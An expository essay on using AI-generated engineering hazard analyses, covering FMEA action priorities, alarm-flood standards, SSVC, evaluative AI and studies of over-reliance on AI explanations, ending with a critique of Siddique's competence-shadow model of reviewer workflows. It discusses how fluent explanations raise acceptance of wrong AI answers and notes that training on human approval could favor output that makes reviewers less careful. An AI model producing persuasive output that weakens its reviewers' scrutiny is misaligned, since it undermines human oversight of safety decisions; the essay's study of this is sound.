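In 2019 AIAG and the German car industry's association, the VDA, published a joint FMEA handbook. One change, according to *Failure Mode and Effects Analysis* (2023) from the VDA's quality center (VDA QMC), is that an "action priority" replaces the RPN. The team looks up its three ratings in a table that gives the most weight to severity, then occurrence, then detection, and the result is a priority of High, Medium or Low.

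Barsalou (2022), in *Investigation into a Potential Reduction of FMEA Efforts Using Action Priority*, explains what each level requires. For a High, the team must improve the design or its controls, or document a strong justification for leaving them alone. For a Medium it should do one or the other, and for a Low it need not do anything. The level therefore indicates how urgently the team should act, not how large the risk is. These combinations show how the table works:

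| Severity | Occurrence | Detection | RPN | Action priority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5 | 2 | 100 | High |
| 2 | 10 | 5 | 100 | Medium |
| 5 | 2 | 10 | 100 | Low |
| 4 (the gauge) | 5 | 5 | 100 | Low |
| 10 (the seal) | 2 | 2 | 40 | Low |
| 10 | 4 | 2 | 80 | High |

The table separates failures that share an RPN, but it gives both the seal and the gauge a Low priority. That is defensible for a rare fault that a sensor would catch. However, if the team has underestimated how often the seal fails and its occurrence rating should be 4, its priority goes straight to High. Such errors are likely when a language model supplies the ratings, as Diwakaruni and Krishnamurthy's tests showed. An AI-generated analysis should therefore list every finding with a severity of 9 or 10 separately, whatever its priority, and show which change in the ratings would raise that priority.

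Barsalou also tested whether the new method saves work, by simulating 10,000 combinations of ratings. Of these, 5,141 had an RPN of at least 100, which some teams use as a threshold for action. Only 3,199 had a High action priority, so a team that acted on those alone would have 38% fewer combinations to address. If it acted on the Mediums as well, the reduction would disappear. The simulation used every rating equally often, which no real FMEA does, but it also shows that the old threshold could miss High combinations, 249 of which had an RPN below 100.

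### Limits on how much can be urgent

In the simulation, almost a third of the combinations were High. If a third of a reviewer's 120 findings were High, judging those 40 at 15 minutes each would take 10 hours, 2 hours more than the reviewer has.

Control rooms have a similar problem with alarms. ISA-18.2, the American standard for alarm systems in process plants, reserves the word "alarm" for a signal that requires a timely response from the operator. Under its targets, about six alarms an hour is very likely acceptable for one operator, and about twelve is the most an operator can manage. More than ten in ten minutes is an alarm flood. The standard also suggests that about 80% of alarms be low priority, 15% medium and 5% high. If half of all alarms were high priority, the label would no longer help an operator decide which to answer first.

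Dividing the 120 findings in the same way would give 6 High, 18 Medium and 96 Low. The reviewer could judge the 24 High and Medium findings in six hours and spend the other two hours on 8 of the Low findings, chosen at random to check the ranking. If a fifth of the Low findings should have been ranked higher, the sample would have about an 84% chance of including at least one of them. If only one should have been, the chance would be 8%, so sampling can expose a generally bad ranking but will probably miss a single serious mistake.

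These shares are useful as a warning sign, but nobody should turn them into a quota. When an analysis labels 40% of its findings High, either the design has serious problems or the scale is too coarse, and the reviewer should find out which before reading on. Under a quota, if ten findings could each kill someone but the AI system may label only six of them High, it will have to give the other four a lower label.

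### Sorting by the action due

Stakeholder-Specific Vulnerability Categorization (SSVC), a method from Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute, sorts software security flaws by what an organization should do about them. The US cybersecurity agency CISA uses a version with four results: Track, Track*, Attend and Act. "Track" means fixing the flaw on the normal schedule, and "Act" means fixing it as soon as possible, with the organization's leaders involved.

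An analyst reaches a result by following a decision tree, answering whether anyone is already exploiting the flaw, whether attackers can automate the attack, whether they would gain partial or total control of the software, and how much the organization's work and the public's well-being depend on the software. Someone who disagrees with the result can point to the answer they think is wrong, which is much harder with a score such as 7.8 out of 10.

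A hazard study could sort its findings in the same way, into "stop now", "fix before raising the flow", "fix at the next planned shutdown" and "record only". The undersized relief valve would go under "fix before raising the flow", because it is large enough for today's production. The plant manager couldn't learn that from a severity score. But the categories don't rank the findings within them, so a reviewer with 20 urgent findings would still have to compare them.

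### Who should set the ranking

The "stakeholder-specific" in SSVC's name means that the same flaw can get different results in different organizations. An AI system can learn from public reports whether attackers are exploiting a flaw, but not whether a hospital runs its intensive-care monitors on the affected server.

In a plant, the missing information might be whether there is a standby pump. Suppose a pump failure that stops production rates 8 for severity, 4 for occurrence and 7 for detection, which makes its action priority High. If a standby pump takes over and the severity falls to 4, the priority is Medium. An AI system given only the main drawing may lack the information that there is a standby pump, and a guessed rating would look just like a well-founded one. In the radiotherapy study by Nair and colleagues, the models' severity ratings might also have differed from the experts'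 partly because the models lacked information about how the clinic works.

It seems best to divide the job. The people responsible for the plant should set the severity scale and the thresholds before the AI system sees any findings. Relyence's software, for example, already lets users customize the priority levels, according to the vendor's help page *FMEA AP (Action Priority)*. The AI system can then propose the ratings it has evidence for and leave the others open, with a note such as "High without a standby pump, Medium with one". Established software should look up the priorities from the ratings, because there is no benefit in having a language model do this from memory.

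This puts work back on the reviewer, and the ranking would save little time if each of the 120 findings came with its own question. But many findings depend on the same few facts, so one answer about standby pumps might settle a dozen of them. The system could ask for those facts before it writes the analysis. A manager whose budget pays for the repairs has a reason to choose lower ratings, so a second person should check any answer that moves a finding out of High.

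### Evidence for several options

A ranking shows the reviewer which finding to judge first. The reviewer then has to compare ways of responding to it, and an AI system can either recommend one or help with the comparison.

Miller (2023), in *Explainable AI Is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI!*, imagines two friends who both have excellent judgment. Bluster always tells you what to do and why, even when unsure. Prudence asks what you are thinking of doing and gives you the evidence for and against it. Miller argues that most AI tools are built like Bluster. Their explanations support the recommended option and count against the others, so a user who disagrees gets no help judging whether another option is better.

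Miller calls the alternative "evaluative AI". The tool may narrow down the options but doesn't have to recommend one. The user chooses which options to examine, and the tool gives evidence for and against each. In Miller's example, a doctor must choose among seven diagnoses for a skin lesion, and the tool highlights three plausible ones. When the doctor selects basal cell carcinoma, a common skin cancer, the tool lists the lesion's color, scarring and location as evidence for it, and the lesion's asymmetric shape and recent change of color as evidence against it.

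Part of the argument comes from research on how experts decide, including a study of trainee anesthesiologists that Miller cites. Trainees who fixed on one explanation did poorly, and those who kept an open mind did not do much better. The best jumped to an early conclusion and then looked for evidence against it. This supports giving people the evidence against an option, but it's a weaker argument against recommendations, since people could treat a recommendation as the early conclusion and test it.

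Miller intends the method for infrequent decisions with medium or high stakes, where an accountable person has time to explore. Approving a hazard study fits that description. Miller also expects the method to take more mental effort than following a recommendation, and notes that it doesn't determine how much the people affected care about each outcome. For example, a list of evidence about adding a second compressor can't establish how much a plant's neighbors should mind the noise.

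### Testing the proposal

*Towards the New XAI* (Le, Miller and colleagues, 2024) tested the idea on 302 members of the public. Each participant judged whether 12 houses had sold for a low, medium or high price, using six features such as age, location and quality of construction. An AI model was right about six of the houses and wrong about the other six, but the participants didn't know this.

The researchers calculated a "weight of evidence" for each feature. They divided the feature's probability if an answer is right by its probability if the answer is wrong, then took the logarithm of that ratio. For example, if 60% of high-priced houses are new and only 20% of the others are, the ratio is 3. Its logarithm is positive, so newness counts as evidence for the answer "high". If the ratio is below 1, the logarithm is negative and the feature counts against the answer.

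One group saw the model's answer and the evidence for it. Another saw the same evidence but not the answer. The third group, which tested Miller's proposal, saw the evidence for and against all three prices but no recommendation.

| | Recommendation and its evidence | Evidence only, answer hidden | Evidence on all three prices |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreed with the model when it was wrong | 73.9% | 54.2% | 53.3% |
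| Disagreed with the model when it was right | 17.8% | 41.3% | 24.4% |
| Brier score (0 is perfect) | 0.29 | 0.30 | 0.27 |
| Time | 17.9 minutes | 18.6 minutes | 18.1 minutes |

People who saw the recommendation agreed with it 82% of the time when it was right and 74% when it was wrong, so they hardly distinguished between the two. With evidence on all three prices, the figures were 76% and 53%, a much larger gap. The differences in time were not statistically significant.

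The overall improvement was small. People get a lower, and therefore better, Brier score by being confident when they are right and unsure when they are wrong. Someone who gave every answer a 50% chance of being right would have scored 0.25, better than the average of any group. The groups did worse than this partly because the houses were deliberately difficult.

Whether the method produces more right answers also depends on how accurate the model is. In the experiment, the method reduced agreement with wrong answers by about 21 percentage points and agreement with right answers by about 7. If those figures stayed the same for a better model, the recommendation would produce more right answers than the method once the model was right more than about 76% of the time. This assumes that everyone who rejected a wrong answer then found the right one. If only half did, the threshold would be 61%.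 Even for a model that is right 90% of the time, a safety engineer might still choose the method, which is slower and makes people more skeptical, if accepting a wrong answer could kill someone and rejecting a right one only meant an extra check.

Le and colleagues also asked 95 other people to explain their answers. For one house, the evidence pointed strongly to a medium price, and every participant chose medium, but the actual price was high. Giving evidence for several options doesn't help when the evidence is misleading. The participants were not experts, and each had only three options to compare.

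### What the comparison costs

A later experiment did find that exploring the evidence took longer. Benk and Miller (2026), in *Same Performance, Hidden Bias*, had 290 people judge whether a theme was present among 16 words, with simulated AI help that was 70% accurate. Those who explored the evidence without a recommendation took 48.5 seconds per decision, compared with 28.9 for those who received only a recommendation. Overall accuracy did not differ significantly, but people who received recommendations needed less evidence before they accepted that a theme was present. Knowing more about the task did not prevent this shift.

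Nobody knows whether engineers would slow down by the same proportion. If they did, a finding that takes 15 minutes to review would take about 25, and the reviewer would get through 19 in eight hours instead of 32. The possible slowdown is a good reason to set out alternatives only for findings near the top of the list.

The strongest evidence against simply listing options comes from intensive care. In *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions*, Sivaraman, Levin and colleagues (2026) gave 228 critical-care physicians difficult cases of sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection. A panel of five experts had rated 14 to 16 possible treatments for each patient. Physicians chose one of the best treatments in 47.1% of cases without AI, 56.3% with a single recommended treatment, 47.9% with two or three options to consider, and 42.9% with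 options to avoid. They did significantly better with one recommendation than with options to avoid, but the differences between one recommendation and several options, and between any kind of advice and none, were not statistically significant.

Physicians who always followed the recommendations would have chosen a best treatment only 31.8% of the time. Many seem to have used the advice as something to argue with before choosing a treatment close to the recommended one. One wrote that it felt as if someone was watching and judging the decision. Physicians who saw several options complained more about confusion, and one found it "frustrating to get opposing recommendations with similar confidence".

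This study tested Miller's proposal only in part, because the AI chose the options and the physicians couldn't ask it about others. But it shows that replacing one answer with three doesn't necessarily make people think harder. In *To Recommend or Not to Recommend* (2025), a study of urgent medical decisions, several participants also reported that a recommendation they disagreed with made them reflect.

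Together, the experiments support a compromise for important findings, which is to recommend one action, put the strongest evidence against it beside it, and compare it with two or three real alternatives. General software design advice can conflict with this. *Human-AI Interaction Design Standards* (2025) sensibly recommends limiting the number of options and highlighting their differences, but it also suggests preselecting the first so that people can act without reading the rest. A hazard study shouldn't have a preselected answer, although preselection is convenient for choices such as a photo filter.

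### A $2 million stop or a $40 million failure

In an invented example, a cooling-water pump at the ammonia plant has a bearing that may be wearing out. Stopping the pump now to replace the bearing costs $2 million, mostly in lost production. If the pump fails in service before the planned shutdown in 90 days, the damage and lost production will cost $40 million. Nobody would be hurt in either case.

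If the probability of failure is p, running the pump costs an average of p × $40 million. Stopping costs $2 million, so it is cheaper on average when p is above 2 ÷ 40, or 5%. A company that couldn't survive a $40 million loss might reasonably stop at a lower probability.

An AI system estimates the probability at 3–8%, and suppose this is correct. At 3%, running the pump costs an average of $1.2 million, so the plant should keep it running. At 8% the average is $3.2 million, so the plant should stop it. The reviewer has a correct estimate and still can't decide. Here is how an AI-generated analysis might report the finding:

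> Pump P-2 shows possible bearing wear. The estimated probability of failure before the next planned shutdown is 3–8%. Failure could cause significant production losses. Further investigation and continued monitoring are recommended.

Each sentence is true, but the analysis leaves out the 5% threshold, and "further investigation" could mean anything from listening to the pump to dismantling it.

Suppose a technician can inspect the bearing in a day for $50,000, with the pump running. The inspection catches 90% of pumps that would fail and raises a false alarm for 10% of those that wouldn't. If the pump passes, its probability of failure falls to between 0.3% and 1%, and the plant can keep it running. If it doesn't pass, the probability rises to between 22% and 44%, and the plant should stop it. Both results are well clear of 5%. The redesigned output could therefore read:

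> A decision is needed by tomorrow on pump P-2, which may have a worn bearing. The recommendation is to inspect it first and stop it only if the inspection finds wear. The strongest reason against this is that the inspection misses one failing pump in ten.

| Option | Cost now | Average total cost at 3% | Average total cost at 8% | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep running for 90 days | Nothing | $1.2 million | $3.2 million | A failure would cost $40 million |
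| Stop and repair now | $2 million | $2 million | $2 million | At least 92% likely to be unnecessary |
| Inspect, then stop only if there is wear | $50,000 | $0.42 million | $0.70 million | Misses one failing pump in ten |

> The 3–8% is calculated from records of similar pumps. The supplier claims the inspection's accuracy, but nobody has checked it. The plant provided the costs of stopping and of failure.

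The new version is longer, which would be wasteful for a sticking gauge, but for this pump it gives the reviewer something to approve or refuse and something to check. An inspection that caught only 60% of failing pumps and raised false alarms for 40% of sound ones would be much less useful. A pump that started with an 8% chance of failing would still have a 5.5% chance after passing, so the plant should stop it either way. The reviewer may therefore do best to spend ten minutes asking the supplier where the 90% comes from.

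The costs can also change how the options rank. If the plant is about to close for a week anyway and stopping costs only $1 million, the threshold falls to 2.5%, below the AI system's entire range. Stopping then beats running without an inspection, although inspecting first is still cheaper on average. Waiting a day for the inspection adds only about $36,000 in expected loss if the 8% risk is spread evenly over 90 days. That estimate would not hold for a bearing that is getting worse quickly, so the analysis should name the signs, such as rising vibration, that would justify stopping at once.

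### Limits that nobody may trade away

This arithmetic works because the company bears both costs. It would be the wrong way to decide whether to replace the relief valve that is too small for the enlarged plant. Suppose a larger valve costs $200,000, and the old one has a 1 in 10,000 chance of contributing to a $100 million accident. The expected loss is $10,000, so the arithmetic favors keeping the old valve. But if the law requires enough relief capacity for the worst case, the owner can't legally run the enlarged plant without that capacity, even to save money.

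There are good reasons for such a rule. The owner would keep the $200,000, while the operators and neighbors would bear much of the risk without having agreed to it. The 1 in 10,000 estimate is also hard to check, and if the true probability were 1 in 100, the expected loss would be $1 million. A company under pressure to raise production can easily persuade itself of the lower probability, and a fixed limit removes the temptation to argue each case.

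Some safety law takes cost into account. In Britain, employers must generally reduce risks "so far as is reasonably practicable", and can refuse a precaution if its cost is grossly disproportionate to the risk it removes. This legal test is still weighted toward safety, and an AI system can't replace it with a simple comparison of average costs.

An analysis should therefore exclude options that break a legal limit from its cost comparison. For the valve, the remaining options might be a larger valve, a second valve beside the old one, or a smaller increase in production that the old valve can handle. The analysis should still list leaving the valve alone, marked "not permitted" with the exact rule, because the AI system may have misread the rule or applied one that doesn't cover this vessel. The reviewer can then check the rule before approving $200,000 for a new valve.

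## Whether clearer output leads to better judgment

Evidence labels, ranked findings and cost tables make an AI-generated analysis easier to follow, but they may also make it easier to agree with, even where it is wrong. Researchers call accepting incorrect AI output "over-reliance."

Suppose an AI system answers 100 yes-or-no questions about a design, such as whether a valve is large enough, and gets 90 right. A reviewer accepts 80% of the right answers and half of the wrong ones, and so is right on 77 questions. The developer then rewrites the output, and the reviewer accepts 95% of the right answers and 65% of the wrong ones. The reviewer is now right on 89 questions, but catches an average of 3.5 of the ten errors instead of 5. If the system had got only 50 answers right, the reviewer would have been right on 65 questions both before and after the rewrite, given the same acceptance rates.

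A researcher who measures only overall accuracy can therefore mistake persuasion for better judgment. A company doesn't need a qualified engineer to accept the 90 right answers, so in a safety review it matters more how many of the ten wrong ones the engineer accepts.

### What researchers knew by 2024

In *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, Bansal and colleagues (2021) gave people an AI adviser that was about as accurate as they were. Participants judged whether reviews of beers and books were positive, or answered questions from the American law school admission test. The advice improved their results, but explanations did not improve them further. People who saw explanations were more likely to accept the AI's answer, whether it was right or wrong.

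In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) tested three ways to make people think harder about an AI's recommendations. They asked 199 people to replace an ingredient in a meal to reduce its carbohydrates. Some participants had to choose an answer before they saw the AI's, some had to wait for it, and some had to click to see it. These "cognitive forcing" designs interrupt the habit of accepting whatever appears on the screen. Taken together, they reduced over-reliance compared with showing the recommendation and its explanation at once. But people gave the lowest ratings to the designs that reduced it most, and the designs mainly helped people who enjoy effortful thinking.

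*Contrastive Explanations That Anticipate Human Misconceptions Can Improve Human Decision-Making Skills* (2024) reviews this kind of work and describes the same trade-off, in which measures that reduce over-reliance often take more time or leave users less satisfied. A developer who asks reviewers which version of an analysis they prefer may therefore pick the one that makes them least careful. Training a model on human approval could also favor analyses that make reviewers less careful.

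*In Search of Verifiability*, which Fok and Weld first circulated in 2023, offers a reason for the disappointing results. They argue that an AI system's explanation improves a decision only if it helps the person verify the answer. If the system solves a maze and draws its route, anyone can follow the line and see whether it crosses a wall. If it judges a book review to be positive and highlights the word "surprising", the reader still has to decide whether the reviewer meant it as praise.

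Explanations in an engineering analysis can be equally easy to read but differ in whether a reviewer can check them. A reviewer can check "The valve passes 9,000 kg an hour and the worst case is 10,400" by following links to the datasheet and the calculation. "The valve is probably too small, because higher production puts more strain on relief systems" is just as readable but gives the reviewer nothing to check.

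The broadest summary from this period is *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (2024), Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone's meta-analysis of 106 experiments. On average, people working with AI did better than people alone, but worse than whichever of the two was better alone. The losses were mainly in decision-making tasks. Combinations tended to help when the people alone were better than the AI alone, which is encouraging for expert reviewers. Whether the AI explained its answers made no significant difference. The experiments date from 2020 to 2023, so few involved explanations as fluent as those language models write now.

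### Explanations written by language models

*Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues, 2026) tested fluent explanations on 320 members of the public. Participants used a table of facts about a person to predict either whether a student had passed a course or whether an adult earned more than a certain amount. GPT-4o's predictions were right between 67% and 76% of the time, depending on the task and the prompt. Some participants saw only the model's prediction. The others also saw an explanation that was neutral, somewhat persuasive or extremely persuasive. The explanation appeared word by word so that people would read it.

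The explanations had no detectable effect on accuracy (p = 0.44, meaning that chance alone would often produce differences this large), but they did affect how often people followed the AI (p = 0.03). Neutral explanations produced the clearest increase, while extremely persuasive ones had less effect, perhaps because people found them unconvincing. Removing sales talk, as a careful developer would, may therefore still leave explanations that make people follow the AI more often without making them more accurate.

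Marusich and colleagues then looked separately at the AI's right and wrong predictions. With explanations, people followed wrong predictions more often, and the increase was at least as large as for right predictions. The researchers had not planned this analysis, so it is weaker evidence than the main result, but it would explain how people could follow a mostly accurate AI more often without becoming more accurate themselves. Participants also learned after every answer whether they had been right, which regularly reminded them that the AI made mistakes, while reviewers of hazard studies rarely get such feedback.

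If Fok and Weld are right, the explanations had little chance to help in these tasks. A paragraph about a student's study time and parents' education can't establish that the student passed, and the participants had no way to look up the result. The experiment therefore shows what happens when a system gives people reasons they can't check. Explanations in a hazard study can be more helpful, but only if they point to datasheets, drawings and calculations.

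Understanding an AI's reasoning better may not change a person's decision. Marusich and colleagues cite Martens and colleagues (2025), who turned technical explanations of a model's predictions into short stories. About nine in ten users found the stories more convincing. The stories also greatly improved people's understanding of the model's reasoning, but they did not affect whether people agreed with the model.

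### From 54% agreement to 75%

*The Narrative AI Advantage* (Lane, Boussioux and colleagues, 2025) reports a field experiment with MIT Solve, which runs competitions for social projects and needed to choose which of 48 health proposals would advance to the next round. The 228 screeners, 72 of them experts, had two and a half minutes for each proposal. They worked without AI advice, with a pass-or-fail recommendation from GPT-4, or with that recommendation and a written reason for it.

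Screeners agreed with GPT-4 54% of the time when they couldn't see its advice, 73% when they saw only its recommendation and 75% when they also saw the reason. Of the 21-percentage-point increase, 19 points came with the recommendation alone and 2 with the addition of the reason. The 54% is not far above chance. Unaided screeners passed 68% of the proposals and GPT-4 passed 42%, so they would have agreed about 47% of the time if they had chosen at random at those rates.

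The written reasons mattered most when GPT-4 recommended rejecting a proposal on subjective grounds, where the screeners had no facts to check. In those cases, a bare recommendation raised the rejection rate by 20 percentage points, and a recommendation with reasons raised it by 32. When the grounds were factual, the increases were 23 points without reasons and 20 with them, not a significant difference. Experts were influenced about as much as everyone else. In an engineering analysis, a severity rating is more subjective than a valve's capacity, so readers may need to be more suspicious of a well-written paragraph supporting the rating.

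More agreement with GPT-4 could still have helped if GPT-4 was right, but the study's several versions differ somewhat on whether it did. In the working paper, which used outside judges' ratings of proposal quality, screeners given bare recommendations chose better proposals than unaided screeners or those who saw reasons. *Narrative AI and the Human-AI Oversight Paradox in Evaluating Early-Stage Innovations* (Lane, Boussioux and colleagues, 2025) reports that both kinds of advice beat unaided screening, but that the reasons brought no further improvement. *AI explanations may do more harm than good* (Wright, 2026) reports that in the latest version, only bare recommendations improved decisions. With reasons, screeners rejected more proposals that an expert panel thought should advance.

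In every version, screeners who saw written reasons followed the recommendations more often than those who saw only the recommendations, but their decisions were no better. However, screening a proposal in two and a half minutes is different from spending 15 minutes on a finding with the datasheet open. Screeners who saw reasons and clicked around the proposal more were more likely to override GPT-4's factual rejections. The extra reading may have made them more skeptical, or they may have read more because they already disagreed.

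MIT Solve's *Generative AI for Philanthropic Workflows* is more positive. It reports that its AI tool halved screening time without lowering evaluation quality, and that novice reviewers benefited most. It also warns that persuasive reasons may lead reviewers to dismiss unconventional ideas with high potential. In a safety review, the equivalent mistake would be dismissing an unusual hazard because the analysis gives a fluent reason for considering it harmless.

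### Results that favor explanations

In some experiments, clearer output has improved judgment. Hood (2023), in *The Devil You Don't Know*, found that experienced professionals were more accurate when an AI system gave them more explainable recommendations. They believed they were relying on the system more, but their measured reliance did not increase, so greater deference doesn't seem to explain the improvement. They were also more accurate when they could choose how much explanation to see, whatever level they chose. Hood did this research in 2020 and 2021, before fluent chatbots were common, so the findings may not apply to the persuasive prose that language models now write.

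Hood also found that people who considered themselves nonexperts accepted more of the AI's recommendations when the format changed each time. This suggests that analyses should keep the same layout from one project to the next.

Marusich and colleagues mention another positive result, from a mushroom-picking experiment at a public art festival, where explanations improved people's decisions. Explanations may have helped there and not in the income task because someone who can see the mushroom can compare it with what the explanation points to. The idea that explanations help when people can check them fits these results better than the idea that more explanation is better, although checkable explanations may not always help and others sometimes may.

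*Think Before You Accept* (2026) describes an experimental design that could test whether a clearer analysis helps, although it involves students, not engineers. Each student received eight AI suggestions for improving a proposal, four sound and four deliberately flawed. One group of 65 students had to accept or reject each suggestion and write a brief justification. Another 65 had to decide on each suggestion without a written justification, and 66 used a version that resembled the batch acceptance in most commercial tools. Because the researchers know which suggestions are flawed, they can tell whether a student has become more discerning or just more reluctant to accept anything.

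An engineering company could use the same design with eight findings from a hazard study, but it would need many reviewers. With six people in each group, it would have only 24 judgments of flawed findings per group. If one group accepted 60% of them and the other 45%, the difference could easily be due to chance.

Checking also becomes harder to sustain as AI systems improve. Knowledge at Wharton's *When Better AI Makes Oversight Harder* describes research by Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon, who argue that organizations may find it harder and more expensive to motivate people to oversee a more reliable system. If each finding takes 15 minutes to check and 8% are wrong, a reviewer comes across a mistake about every three hours. If one in 1,000 is wrong, a reviewer comes across one every 250 hours on average, or more than six working weeks. A reviewer who has found nothing for a month may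 stop looking, and has no new reason to continue just because the explanations are clearer.

### How an AI's draft can narrow the search

These experiments mostly concern whether people accept an answer that is in front of them. A hazard study can also fail because of a hazard that isn't in it. In Siddique's model of the competence shadow, four mechanisms reduce the reviewer's ability to find what the AI missed:

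| Mechanism | What happens | Assumed share of ability left |
|---|---|---|
| Scope framing | The AI's categories make hazards outside them harder to think of | 0.8 |
| Attention allocation | The reviewer spends 70% of the effort checking the AI's findings and 30% looking for others | 0.3 |
| Confidence asymmetry | The reviewer drops some of their own findings because the AI didn't report them | 0.7 |
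| Time compression | Managers cut the schedule, for example from 40 hours to 24, because the draft took only minutes | 0.6 |

In Siddique's example of a robot that cares for elderly people, the AI might organize its analysis around mechanical failures and collisions. A reviewer could check every line and never ask how someone with dementia might react to the robot. If the question occurs to them, they may drop it because they assume a system trained on so many analyses would have included it. Checking a list also produces visible progress, while an open-ended search for omissions may find nothing.

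Siddique multiplies the four values because each mechanism reduces whatever ability the others have left. The first three give 0.8 × 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.168, and time compression lowers this to about 0.10. By this estimate, the reviewer keeps about a tenth of their normal ability to find hazards that the AI missed.

Let *a* be the share of real hazards that the AI finds, *h* the share that the reviewer would find alone, and *s* the combined factor of 0.10. If the reviewer reads the AI's draft first, the share they find together is:

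Q = a + (1 − a) × s × h

Siddique sets *a*, the share of hazards the AI finds, at 0.65 and *h*, the share a reviewer finds without AI, at 0.85. Out of 100 hazards, the AI finds 65 and misses 35. A reviewer with no shadow would find 85% of those 35, or about 30, for a total of 95. A reviewer in the shadow finds only 3 of them, for a total of 68, which is 17 fewer than the 85 the reviewer would have found without any AI.

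The formula also shows how good the AI would have to be to avoid this loss. Setting Q equal to *h* and solving for *a* gives:

a = h × (1 − s) ÷ (1 − s × h)

With the same numbers, the threshold is 0.836. Siddique prints 0.74, which must be a mistake, because an AI that found 74% of the hazards would bring the total to only about 76%. The corrected threshold is almost as high as the reviewer's own 85% because the reviewer adds almost nothing to what the AI finds, so the AI must nearly match that rate alone.

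### Four ways to arrange the work

Siddique considers reading the AI's draft first to be the default in current research, and compares it with three other arrangements. In "independent analysis", people and the AI each analyze the system without seeing the others' work, and a lead analyst combines the results. In "tool augmentation", people do all the safety reasoning and the AI does the formatting, cross-references and other paperwork. In "human-initiated exploration", a person finishes their own analysis and then asks the AI what it left out.

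Each arrangement has its own formula:

| Arrangement | Share of hazards found | Siddique's result |
|---|---|---|
| Read the AI's draft first | a + (1 − a) × s × h | 0.68 |
| Independent analysis by *k* people and the AI | 1 − r × b − (1 − r) × (1 − h)ᵏ × (1 − a) | 0.88 |
| AI does only the paperwork | h × (1 − e × d) | 0.84 |
| Person first, then the AI | h + (1 − h) × c × (1 − v) × a | 0.90 |

For independent analysis, *r* is the correlation between the analysts (0.3), and *b* is the chance of a blind spot that they all share (0.4). For paperwork, *e* is the chance that safety reasoning slips into the AI's part of the job (3%), and *d* is the share of hazards this would affect (half). When the person goes first, *c* is the share of the AI's new findings that the person accepts (70%), and *v* is how much seeing the person's analysis narrows the AI's search, which Siddique sets at 0.3.

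These results are weaker evidence against reading the AI's draft first than they appear, because the values behind them are illustrative, as Siddique acknowledges, and nobody had measured them in safety engineering. He chose them to be consistent with research on automation, including a field experiment in which AI help lowered consultants' performance by 19 percentage points on tasks beyond the AI's ability. That experiment shows that AI help can do harm, but we can't infer from it whether a safety engineer keeps 80% or 95% of their ability to think outside the AI's categories. Siddique therefore calls for controlled studies in which safety engineers work under each arrangement.

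The comparison is also unfair because the 0.88 for independent analysis comes from three people and an AI, while the 0.68 comes from one person and an AI. The figures are 0.84 and 0.68 with one person in each case, and 0.88 and 0.73 with three. Independent analysis still leads by about 15 points, but its advantage over one person working alone disappears. Without the AI, the formula still gives 0.88 for the three-person team, so the AI adds almost nothing there.

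The 0.84 is also too low. A list that combines one person's findings with the AI's must contain at least the 85% of hazards that the person finds alone. The formula gives a lower figure because the assumed blind spots also reduce what the person finds. Even without the AI, it gives one person a score of 0.78 instead of 0.85. If the shared blind spots were no larger than the 15% that the person misses anyway, one person and an AI working independently would find about 92% of the hazards.

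Time makes an even bigger difference. Siddique writes that time compression also applies to the person's own analysis in human-initiated exploration, but he leaves it out when calculating the 0.90. The next table applies his formulas to one reviewer, first with the full 40 hours and then with 24.

| Arrangement | 40 hours | 24 hours |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewer without AI | 0.85 | 0.51 |
| Read the AI's draft first | 0.70 | 0.68 |
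| Independent analysis | 0.84 | 0.76 |
| AI does only the paperwork | 0.84 | 0.50 |
| Person first, then the AI | 0.90 | 0.67 |

A reviewer with 40 hours does far better by working through the problem before seeing the AI's draft than by starting from the draft. With 24 hours, the two approaches are almost equal, and both beat working without AI. Much of the loss in Siddique's main example therefore comes from comparing a rushed reviewer who has AI with an unhurried one who doesn't. If managers are going to cut the hours anyway, the AI's draft may help.

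In the table, a reviewer with 60% of the time finds 60% as many hazards. This is probably too pessimistic, because people tend to find the obvious ones early. Suppose instead that the reviewer finds the same fraction of the remaining hazards each hour. A reviewer who finds 85% in 40 hours would then find 68% in 24. Reviewing before reading the draft would give about 0.78, and reading the draft first about 0.69, so the order would matter again, though less than in Siddique's comparison.

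The model also counts only the real hazards that people find. In the model, a reviewer keeps every real hazard the AI reports, and false ones don't lower the score. An AI that reported 65 real hazards and 500 imaginary ones would get the same score as one that reported only the 65, although judging the imaginary ones at 15 minutes each would take 125 hours. In the hospital study of a radiotherapy system, staff had to discard more than half of the AI's suggestions. Every hazard also counts equally, so missing a sticking gauge lowers the score as much as missing a reactor explosion.

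### What to fix in the output and what to fix in the schedule

Good output design can reduce the time a reviewer spends checking the AI's findings. In Siddique's model, checking takes 70% of the effort. If links, inputs and test cases halved that, and the reviewer spent all the time saved looking for other hazards, that search would take 65% of the effort. With the full 40 hours, the result for a reviewer who reads the draft first would rise from 0.70 to 0.76. Even if checking took no time, the result would reach only 0.82, below the 0.85 for a reviewer working alone, because the draft would still affect what the reviewer thinks of and which of their own findings they trust.

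Clearer output also helps people reject false findings, a benefit the model leaves out. A reviewer who can open the datasheet in ten seconds is more likely to notice that the AI has misread the valve's capacity. Evidence against a recommendation may help too. In the house-price experiment that tested Miller's proposal, people who saw evidence on every option accepted fewer wrong answers.

A better layout helps much less with a hazard that nobody has thought of. An analysis can list the parts of the plant it didn't cover, which may prompt a reader to ask a useful question. But the AI system also draws up that list, using its own categories, so the robot analysis could list gripper wear as unexamined and still not mention dementia.

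The reviewer can reduce this problem by spending two hours with the drawings and writing down the hazards they expect before opening the AI-generated analysis. They could then compare the two lists and look closely at any hazard that appears on only one. This resembles Buçinca and colleagues' design in which people answered before seeing the AI's answer. It also fits the usual way of working, because the AI can draft its analysis at any time as long as the reviewer doesn't read it yet. If the AI doesn't see the reviewer's list either, the list can't narrow the AI's search, and the result of Siddique's formula for going first rises from 0.90 to 0.92.

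Having reviewers answer before they see the AI's answer has drawbacks. Spending two hours on this takes up a quarter of an eight-hour review, time in which they could judge eight findings. People may also become attached to their own answers. In the experiment on deceptive hotel reviews, participants usually kept their own answer when a more accurate system disagreed.

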